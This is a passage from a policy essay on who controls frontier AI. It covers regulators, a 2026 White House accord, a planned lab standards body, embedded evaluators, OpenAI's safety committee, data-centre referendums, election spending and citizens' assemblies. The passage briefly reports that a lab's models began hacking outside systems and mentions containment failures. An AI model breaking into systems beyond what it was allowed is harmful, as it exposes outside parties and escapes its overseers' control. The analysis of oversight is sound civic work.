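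The committee holds that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately "rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". This would give the final decision to ministers rather than to the labs or Parliament. British ministers usually have a majority in the Commons, and they often fill in the details of a law through regulations that MPs can reject but not normally amend. The Commons last rejected such a regulation in 1979. If ministers set the level of acceptable risk only in regulations like these, MPs would have a veto that they almost never use. MPs would have more control if they debated and voted on the main limits in the bill itself.

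Parliament can also question witnesses. In October 2026 the same committee heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left over safety, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Officials and the AI Security Institute appeared last. A hearing like this lets voters learn what each witness knew, but it can't stop a company from developing or releasing a model.

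The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reached a similar view in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates them, and that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. It called for an AI bill and a new regulator.

### Who holds which right

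The table covers laws written specifically for AI. General laws on negligence or computer misuse may also apply, mostly after the harm.

| Jurisdiction | Approve or veto a release | Stop | Review | Propose, be consulted or appeal | Largest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | Nobody | The Commission, for models on the EU market | The AI Office, with access to source code | Anyone can complain; the scientific panel can send warnings; the Board gives opinions; companies can contest fines | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
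| California | Nobody | Nobody | The Office of Emergency Services, through reports; independent assessors | Employees can report dangers | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | Nobody | Nobody | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No special right | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal law | Nobody | Nobody | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, if developers agree | No special right | None |
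| United Kingdom | Nobody | Nobody | The AI Security Institute, if developers agree | No special right | None |

None of the five resembles the imaginary country whose agency licensed releases and could halt training. The second column is the most striking, because medicines and aircraft routinely need approval before sale.

### Captured or outmatched regulators

Many people doubt that a stronger agency would help because they worry that it would be outmatched or captured. An outmatched regulator wants to control a company but lacks the staff or knowledge, while a captured one has the means but has come to see things as the company does.

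There is good evidence that regulators are outmatched. Thirty-six people can't examine every frontier model closely, and each developer can put more engineers than that on a single launch. Hiring outside experts helps, as the AI Act allows, but the burden of proof matters more. When an agency must show that a model is dangerous before it can act, any shortage of staff favours the developer. Requiring the developer to show that the model is safe enough before release gives it a reason to produce clear evidence quickly, because a shortage of staff could then hold up the release. This requirement would also delay models that would have done no harm.

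Capture is harder to measure. In 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of it in AI, according to SCL, a British society for technology law. The committee recommended stronger governance inside the responsible ministry and the regulators to guard against capture and groupthink, as IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* reports. Two years later Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). ARIA doesn't regulate anyone, so the case is better evidence of close ties between government and the AI industry than of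 a captured regulator.

*Trust but Verify*, which advises California on how to implement SB 53, is a milder example. It discloses that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI. There's no sign that these moves distorted the advice. But few people understand frontier models well, and an official who may want a job at a lab in two years has a reason not to antagonize the labs.

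Companies' support for a law is by itself weak evidence of capture. OpenAI backed SB 813 while the main software trade association opposed it, and Lehane wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills because of the recent jump in capabilities. That explanation may be true, and a law requiring audits may also favor large labs by costing them little and small rivals a good deal.

Having no regulator also leaves the company in charge, which is the usual reply to the capture argument. But a captured agency can be worse than none if its licence reassures the public or protects the developer from lawsuits. Legislators can lower the risk by making officials wait before they join a company they have regulated, and by requiring the agency to publish its reasons. They can also write clear limits into the statute, so that an official who licenses a model above them has plainly broken the law. With wide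 discretion, an official could favour a company without anyone noticing.

### Experts and the public's choice

Clear limits also help with the more philosophical objection that handing decisions to experts takes them away from the public. A computer security specialist may know better than anyone how likely a model is to help a thief, but she has no special knowledge of how much theft a society should accept in return for faster software. If her agency settles both questions, it is treating the second, which is political, as a technical matter.

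Thomas Christiano, the philosopher who argued for an equal say, has proposed a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims and leave the means to legislators and experts. The Commons committee holds a version of this view, that scientists should inform decisions about risk and ministers should make them. For AI, a legislature might set a limit on how much extra danger it will tolerate, and an agency would then assess whether a given model exceeds that limit.

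The hospital model shows why the division is hard to maintain. In the developer's test, 2 of 40 novices broke in without the model, and 5 of 40 did so with the model and its safeguards, an increase of 7.5 percentage points. With groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 20 (a 95 percent confidence interval). If the statute forbade the release of any model that raises novices' success rate by more than 10 points, the agency would have to grant the licence if it had to prove that the model exceeds the limit, but refuse it if the developer had to prove that the model stays within it. With the same success rates, the developer would need nearly 1,000 people in each group to rule out an increase above 10 points.

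Even after a legislature sets a limit, the outcome depends on who has to prove what, and if the statute doesn't specify this, officials decide it. Whether to risk allowing a harmful release or delaying a harmless one is as political a question as where to set the limit. Legislators can answer it without understanding the tests in detail, by stating who bears the burden of proof and how sure the agency must be.

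Legislators can't foresee every number that will need changing, so they also need a way to take back decisions they have delegated. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can change that figure, but the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change within three months. This lets experts keep the rule up to date while elected politicians keep a veto, provided that the politicians notice the change and understand which companies it would exempt.

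## Giving power to oversight boards and industry bodies

A legislature that delegates a decision can take it back by passing another law. This is harder with many of the bodies that oversee American AI companies, because no legislature gave them their powers. The companies set up some of them, and the White House set up another. Their titles are a poor guide to how much control they give the public. It is more useful to ask who appoints and removes the members, who pays, what the members may see, what they may block, who can overrule them, and what they must publish.

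Meta's Oversight Board, which has reviewed decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram since 2020, is partly independent of Meta and has some power over it. Meta chose the first co-chairs and funds the board through a trust, but it can't take the money back. The board can overturn Meta's decision about a particular post, and it publishes its reasons. But Meta can reject the board's policy recommendations, so a user can win an appeal over one post while the rule behind the decision stays in place.

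The answers also depend on one another. If a board could block the release of the model that helped novices break into hospital networks but saw only the developer's summary of the tests, it would probably approve most of what the developer wanted. Full access without the power to block a release is of little use unless the board's members can publish what they find.

### September and October 2026 in Washington

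On 12 September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan to pace AI development and allow more time to manage its risks. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, quickly endorsed it. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that President Trump rejected the idea within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins.

On 14 September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" (KSL, *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*). Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, describes this as a threat against companies that tried to slow down. The quoted words don't mention slowing down, but executives who had called for a slowdown two days earlier had good reason to feel threatened.

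On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new name for AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and are meant to keep models from breaking into other systems.
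2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company acts on them.

Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company picks its own auditor, and the auditor has no power to block anything. All the reports go to the company's own directors. In company law, an "independent" director is usually one who has no job at the company and no large business with it, but shareholders still elect her. The published terms do not require a company to make its auditor's findings public.

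Internal checks may be weaker than they sound. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that receives such warnings directly would be an improvement if its members were willing to overrule the chief executive.

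The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards, and acknowledged that turning the four layers into law might later make sense. Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the Accord as a path to self-regulation but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

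The next day an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation, which the FTC had opened earlier in the year, also covers the evaluator METR (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). It could force executives to testify (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*). By 15 October the FTC had sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents about their recent safety incidents (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*).

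This inquiry could give the Accord some of the legal force it lacks. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often treated broken privacy promises as deception. A lab that falsely advertised having the four layers of control might face the same charge. But the FTC might not bring such a case. Austin quotes one of its officials as saying, "We need to win this SI race absolutely, and we are winning."

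On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, under Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, as a member, while *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes him as leading it jointly with Clayton. Either way, Ferguson now belongs to a group charged with keeping America ahead in AI and is investigating two of the companies it relies on to do so. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, but none of them has a right to be heard.

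### Whether an elected president is enough

Trump supervises the labs without any statute written for the purpose, but unlike the lab executives, he won a national election. Some scholars think presidential control is more democratic than leaving agencies to themselves. Elena Kagan, who later joined the Supreme Court, argued in *Presidential Administration* (2001) that a president who directs the agencies makes them more accountable, because voters know whom to hold responsible. Letting the labs police themselves is also a policy that an elected president may choose. Voters who dislike it can punish his party, as they did in November 2026, though mostly for other reasons.

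The opposing answer is that an election authorises a president to carry out the law, not to make it. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised him to. Austin makes a similar complaint about the events of autumn 2026, none of which, she says, reflected "a legislative choice, a transparent process, or a public vote". In her view, the Accord lets the administration endorse the cooperation it likes and threaten the companies over cooperation it doesn't. Voters can't vote Trump himself out, because the Constitution bars him from a third term.

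A story Trump told on television in November shows what is missing. He said that somebody had reported a leader at a major AI company for "doing something bad with AI", and that a phone call warning of jail changed the leader's behaviour. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Jail Warning Changed Unnamed AI Company Leader's Behavior* notes that he named neither the leader nor the company, and that nobody has verified the account. The objection to the commerce secretary's warning over GPT-5.6 applies even more strongly here, because voters don't know what the leader did or which law was involved.

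The case for presidential control is therefore much stronger for an FTC investigation than for a private warning. The FTC investigates under statutes that Congress passed, a company can fight a subpoena in court, and the public will learn of any lawsuit. That is an ordinary, imperfect democratic process, even if the FTC is less independent since Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025. A private warning meets none of Dahl's criteria, even though an elected official gives it. Kagan's argument doesn't apply to it either, because voters can hold a president responsible only for actions they know about.

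### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Meanwhile, three of the labs were planning their own oversight body. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the labs hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

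Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The labs have not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules. They first wanted a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order to create one did not win enough support inside the administration, so the lack of oversight is not entirely their fault.

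Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it through fees, and it can fine them or expel them. That sounds like an industry governing itself, but a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has a hold over it at every stage:

1. FINRA can operate only because the SEC has registered it, after checking that its rules serve the public interest and that its board includes people who represent investors. Federal law then requires nearly every firm that deals with the public to join.
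2. FINRA must submit its proposed rules to the SEC. For most of them, the SEC invites public comment and then approves or rejects the rule, within 240 days at the latest.
3. The SEC can add to, change or delete FINRA's existing rules on its own initiative.
4. It can inspect FINRA's records and examine how well it does its work.
5. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC, which can reduce or cancel the penalty, and then to a federal court.
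6. If FINRA fails to enforce the rules, the SEC can restrict its activities or revoke its registration. It can also remove FINRA officers and directors who abuse their authority.
7. The SEC can take a brokerage firm to court itself, even if FINRA has done nothing.

SAFA, as planned, would have none of these checks. The labs could copy some of them by contract, for example by agreeing to publish draft standards for comment or to let an outside panel hear appeals. But the companies that sign a contract can agree to change it, and no contract can make an unwilling company join. If SAFA told a member to delay a release, the member could resign and release the model anyway, whereas a broker that leaves FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public.

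SAFA's power to certify auditors is the one that most needs supervision. The Accord requires each company to use an outside auditor, and SAFA would decide who qualifies. The labs would then control who may audit them, unless they also had to use independent verifiers like those California's SB 813 provides for.

Austin says FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it. American courts seem to partly agree. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled provisionally that FINRA could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably cannot lawfully use that much government power without supervision. Still, public oversight doesn't guarantee competence. Neither FINRA nor the SEC uncovered Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, the largest in history, although FINRA supervised his firm and the SEC had received detailed warnings for years.

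### Evaluators inside the labs

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees much the same access as its own staff. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is fair as far as access goes. But a bank can't remove its examiners, and if it ignores them, their agency can order it to change its practices. Anthropic invited METR in and can presumably end the arrangement, and METR can't order Anthropic to do anything.

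METR's real power is that it can publish reports Anthropic can't veto, although Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions. This power is considerably stronger than an auditor's under the Accord, where findings may never leave the company. It depends on the redactions staying narrow and on somebody outside being willing to act on METR's findings. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

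In November, OpenAI made agreements with four organisations: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. An evaluator can refuse the delay, but may find this difficult if it hopes OpenAI will renew its access, particularly if the report is due in the week of a product launch.

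Money raises similar doubts. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from labs for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, invested in the start-up Goodfire in 2025. The FTC's inquiry now covers METR, which may hesitate to publish a report that supports a slowdown while an administration that opposes one is going through its files.

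### The attorneys general and OpenAI's nonprofit

A committee of a charity may hold the strongest power to stop a frontier model in the United States. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities, so when it restructured in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to object. The attorneys general obtained several conditions. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation keeps control of the company's board. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the interests of shareholders. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release.

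On paper, this committee can halt a release, which no auditor under the Accord can do. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The conditions required only that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, not be directors of the company. To halt a release against the company's wishes, the committee would have to rely on the support of colleagues who sit on both boards.

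The attorneys general can step in if the foundation fails, but they can't stop a model just because they think it is dangerous. They would have to persuade a judge that the foundation had neglected its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI wrote that mission, so, as with SB 53, public officials would be holding a company to a standard it set for itself.

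The attorneys general of Delaware and California can take OpenAI's foundation to court over its mission. Both are elected, so voters in those two states have some control, though Delaware has only about a million residents. Someone in Ohio or Kenya has no part in choosing either official. The attorneys general also lack this power over Google and Anthropic, because no charity controls those companies.

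The table compares FINRA with the American bodies discussed so far. Several entries for SAFA are blank because the labs have not announced those details.

| Question | Auditor under the Accord | SAFA (planned) | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's safety committee | FINRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints and removes? | The company | Probably the labs | METR picks its staff; Anthropic controls access | The foundation's board | Member firms and the board; the SEC can remove for misconduct |
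| Who pays? | Presumably the company | The labs | Mainly METR's donors | OpenAI's foundation | Member firms |
| What may it see? | What the company shows it | – | Much of what employees see | Safety and security practices | Brokers' books and records |
| What may it block? | Nothing | – | Nothing | A release | A broker's business |
| Who can overrule it? | The company | Probably the labs | Anthropic, by ignoring its advice | In practice, the foundation's board | The SEC, then the courts |
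| What must it publish? | Nothing | – | Nothing, but it may publish reports | No known duty | Its rules and most penalties |

### Speed and knowledge against self-interest

There are serious arguments for letting the industry write its own standards. The SEC can take most of a year to review a single FINRA rule, and in that time a lab may release several models and make a safety test obsolete. The labs also know things about their models that no agency does. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes its aim as contributing to an industry-wide effort whose results could later inform formal standards. The institute isn't seeking to mandate requirements.

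Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent bodies to set standards and audit them, not a regulator that the White House controls. The events of that autumn give some support to his worry about White House control. But they don't show that the labs should control the standards body instead, and a body created by statute could still be independent of the White House.

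Self-regulation has worked in at least one dangerous industry. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends engineers from one company to inspect another's plants. A poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. The utilities had a strong reason to be strict with one another, because a second accident anywhere could have closed all their plants. The institute also had the backing of a federal regulator that could shut a plant down.

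AI labs only partly share that interest. A catastrophe would probably turn the public against all of them, but after a smaller failure at one lab, customers may just move to another. The labs would also be judging one another's incidents, so OpenAI might be lenient about a containment failure at Google if it expected to need the same leniency later.

The other main charge is that the labs will use safety rules to keep out competitors. They have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they can slow down together, and the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Even a sensible rule could keep out competitors. If the required tests cost $20 million for each model, a lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on testing a new release,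 while a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend 20 percent.

Companies have abused standards bodies in this way before. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where everyone had an equal vote. Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the antitrust immunity for lobbying governments didn't protect the steel companies. If only the three founding labs could vote in SAFA, they could control its decisions without recruiting anyone.

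Some people may object to being excluded, while others object that AI development is too slow. A September 2026 lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Austin thinks the Accord looks like "a soft antitrust waiver" for the companies' safety meetings. Such a waiver is weak because a president's approval doesn't stop private citizens from suing, and the next administration could take a different view.

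Public supervision would protect the labs from antitrust law much better. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to the fixed commissions that stock exchanges charged, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. So the labs have a selfish reason to accept a public supervisor. Congress could offer to exempt safety agreements from antitrust law only if a public agency could reject SAFA's rules, hear appeals from companies that SAFA shuts out, and dismiss directors who abuse their position.

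## Giving power to the public directly

Even if Congress made that bargain with the labs, a voter could influence a lab only through Congress, then an agency, then SAFA. In 2026, voters in some American towns could vote directly on whether companies may build data centres there. A binding vote gives the public more power than any other method. Elections give people power over their representatives, citizens' assemblies and online consultations usually let them advise, and a poll only records what they think.

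### Votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, 41 local measures on restricting data centres were on the ballot in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters sided against data centres in 40 of them. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that the exception was Harwood, North Dakota, and that 77 percent of all voters opposed development. This percentage isn't an estimate of national opinion, because a town is more likely to hold such a vote if its residents have already organised against a project.

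What a vote does in law depends on the kind of measure.

| Kind of measure | Example | What the vote does | Decision right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban | Monterey Park, California | Prohibits data centres in the city until voters decide otherwise | Approve, since only voters can lift the ban |
| Veto referendum | Augusta Township, Michigan | Upholds or repeals the township board's rezoning of 522 acres for industry | Veto |
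| Voter-approval rule | Port Washington, Wisconsin | Makes the city ask voters before it grants a developer large tax incentives | Approve |
| Advisory question | A question on whether to allow data centres | Gives officials a view that they may ignore | Be consulted |

Monterey Park, a city of 58,000 near Los Angeles, voted to ban data centres in June 2026 by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. An investment firm had proposed a data centre that would have stood 500 feet from homes and used three times as much electricity as the whole city, Techstrong.it reports. The city council imposed a temporary moratorium in January, and the firm eventually withdrew. Only the voters can lift the ban, whereas a later council could have let the moratorium lapse.

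Port Washington's measure gives voters only limited power. The city must now ask them before it grants tax incentives of more than $10 million, but a developer that can manage without the incentives doesn't need their approval. About 66 percent of voters backed the measure in April, after residents had opposed a $15 billion campus that a developer is building with OpenAI and Oracle, according to the Washington Examiner's *Wisconsin town becomes first to restrict data centers as pushback grows nationwide* (2026). Construction Owners reported that a Milwaukee business association sued to block the measure, arguing that it may conflict with state law.

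Mahoney writes that voters everywhere but Harwood banned construction or halted all planned facilities. This is probably too strong, because the tracker he links to, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), also includes advisory questions, which have no effect until officials act on them.

According to Mahoney, more than half of the measures came from citizens' petitions rather than from officials. Such petitions come unusually close to meeting Dahl's requirement that members control the agenda, though their rules can defeat people who have no lawyers or money. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures against a rezoning because the petitions left out the legal descriptions of the land, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. A campaign to ban data centres above 25 megawatts throughout Ohio had to collect 413,487 valid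 signatures between 26 March and 1 July, or more than 4,200 a day. Residents can also try to remove officials. In Augusta Township, where the board had unanimously approved the rezoning, opponents tried to recall its members and overturn the decision, Ballotpedia reports.

None of the November measures dealt with what a company trains or releases. Mahoney also notes that data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour. If well-organised towns keep refusing them, more may be built where residents find it harder to object.

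Voters could in principle decide about models too. California lets citizens propose statutes, and the governor can't veto one that voters pass, so Californians could enact the ban on dangerous releases that Newsom vetoed in 2024. But the legislature can't amend such a statute without another public vote unless the text allows it, which is awkward for rules about tests that go out of date within months. Companies can use the same procedure. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other firms spent about $200 million on a successful measure that let them treat their drivers as contractors and that requires seven-eighths of each legislative chamber to agree to any amendment.

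### What the midterm elections decided

Americans also elected a new Congress on the day of those 41 votes. Democrats won both houses, but it is hard to tell how much AI affected the result, because each vote for a candidate also covered every other issue. In July, candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

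AI money was easier to see. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. The money came from two networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

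Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations by AI companies and leading industry figures at more than $180 million. That figure is much higher than $79 million because it covers what donors gave, including to groups that don't disclose their donors, rather than what the super PACs spent on races for Congress. One such group is Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future that campaigns against stricter regulation and presents itself as a broad public movement, according to Citation Needed.

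By late June, groups in favour of safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million (Fortune, 2026). But much of the money on the safety side came from the industry too. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition restricts that donation, but using it for other work could free up the nonprofit's remaining money for elections. Andreessen and Horowitz together gave $50 million, as much as a million people giving $50 each, so even if the two sides were evenly matched, people were far from having an equal opportunity to influence the elections.

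The largest contest was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, sought the Democratic nomination. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future showed that it could make campaigning harder for a legislator who had regulated AI, but voters didn't choose an opponent of regulation.

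Both networks could claim success in the other primaries. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won, and two were still waiting for their elections. Every candidate Public First had backed had won except Bores. Because the networks have opposing aims, it is more likely that they mostly picked candidates who were already going to win than that both persuaded the voters. Sledge found that they put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

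Most of the Republicans either network backed in close races lost. In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Altman had admitted in October that AI money in politics was not working.

The money may still have had effects that a count of wins and losses would miss. Campaign Legal Center points out that spending can decide who is able to run, and whether a newly elected politician supports a bill that her donors oppose. A legislator might quietly drop a bill because she saw what Bores went through and knows that Leading the Future still has more than $20 million.

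### Polls

A good poll gives everyone a roughly equal chance of being asked and counts each answer equally, but nobody has to act on the result. In a survey by the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, nearly 80 percent of 1,588 people thought it extremely or very important to develop AI in a way that protects workers, according to Route Fifty's *California’s ‘digital democracy’ initiative invites residents to help shape AI policy* (2026). A similar share, 77 percent, voted against data centres in November, and unlike the survey, those votes changed laws.

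The survey questions also involved no tradeoffs. Almost anyone will agree to protect workers when the question includes no downside, and 92 percent agreed with holding governments accountable for their own use of AI. A legislator would learn more by asking how long people would wait for a useful product if the delay made jobs safer. But the pollster chooses the questions, and a union federation and a software company would probably choose different ones.

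Many people also answer questions about AI that they have never thought about. James Fishkin, an American political scientist, developed the deliberative poll to deal with this. Organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. California 100's *California Considers* (2023) describes a deliberative poll on the state's future that covered 56 policies and had a control group. The second survey shows what people think after they have looked into a subject, but officials are free to ignore either survey.

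### How a citizens' assembly works

In a deliberative poll, each person answers the organisers' questions alone. Members of a citizens' assembly have to write something together. Most assemblies go through six steps:

1. Invitation. The organisers write to thousands of randomly chosen homes. Usually only a few percent of people reply, and more of them can afford to take part if the organisers pay members and cover childcare.
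2. Lottery. A computer draws the members from those who volunteered, so that the panel resembles the population in such things as age, sex and education.
3. Evidence. Members question specialists, campaigners and people whom the issue affects. Whoever picks the witnesses can tilt the result, so a good organiser has people with opposing views choose them and lets members call others.
4. Deliberation. Members discuss the evidence in small groups, with facilitators who keep confident speakers from taking over.
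5. Recommendations. Members draft proposals and vote on them, often with a threshold well above half.
6. Official reply. The authority that set up the assembly announces which proposals it accepts, and why it rejects the others.

Snohomish County in Washington State held an assembly on AI after a radio station reported that some local governments in the state were using the technology without clear policies. Forty randomly chosen residents met over three weekends to consider bias, accuracy, data centres and how AI might improve county services, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Together they spent more than 1,000 hours on the work and passed 35 of more than 50 proposals. The topic suited a county assembly because it concerned the county government's own use of AI, which the county can change. The county would have had no power to carry out recommendations on releasing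 frontier models, however thoughtful they were.

An assembly's power depends largely on what happens to its recommendations. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised the 150 members of France's citizens' convention on climate that he would pass on their proposals "without filter". He later rejected or weakened many of them, and the members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for its response. Ireland's assembly on abortion fared better. Its 99 members recommended legalisation in 2017, a parliamentary committee considered the subject, and the government called a referendum, in which 66 percent of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. A country could likewise have an assembly study how much risk to accept from AI models and then let the public set the limit by referendum, though it could hardly do this for each release.

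### The arithmetic of the lottery

Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for a 100-seat assembly on AI. People with technical jobs make up 20 percent of the population but 40 percent of the volunteers, perhaps because the subject interests them. If the organisers draw names at random, every volunteer has a 10 percent chance of a seat, and technical workers will probably take about 40 seats, twice their share of the population.

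To make the panel representative, the organisers would reserve 20 seats for the 400 technical volunteers and 80 for the other 600. Each technical volunteer would then have a 5 percent chance of a seat, and each of the other volunteers would have a 13.3 percent chance.

| Rule | Seats for technical workers | Chance for a technical volunteer | Chance for any other volunteer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
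| Equal chances | About 40 | 10% | 10% |
| Compromise | 30 | 7.5% | 11.7% |
| Representative panel | 20 | 5% | 13.3% |

Whenever some groups volunteer more readily than others, a panel cannot both be representative and give every volunteer an equal chance of a seat. Both principles are egalitarian, and a volunteer who works in technology could fairly complain that the organisers lowered her chance of a seat because of her job.

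The complaint is much weaker if we count everyone who was invited. Suppose the organisers wrote to 10,000 people at random, of whom 2,000 had technical jobs. A representative panel would seat 20 of those 2,000 and 80 of the other 8,000, which is 1 percent of each group. If seats were drawn by lot from those who replied, the chances would be about 2 percent for technical workers and 0.75 percent for everybody else. The assembly is meant to represent the public, not just the people who replied, so this seems a good reason to prefer the representative panel. But the panel equalises only the average chances of the two groups, and someone who throws the letter away because they work nights still has no chance of a seat.

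Real assemblies use quotas to balance several characteristics at once, which can leave some volunteers almost certain of a seat and others with almost no chance of one. In 2021 Bailey Flanigan and other computer scientists published a selection method that makes the lowest chance any volunteer has of being chosen as high as the quotas allow.

Quotas correct only for the traits that organisers measure. If people who fear AI are more likely to volunteer, a panel can match the census on age, sex and race and still be more fearful of AI than the public. Organisers can ask volunteers about their attitude to AI and set quotas for that too, although someone who badly wants a seat may lie.

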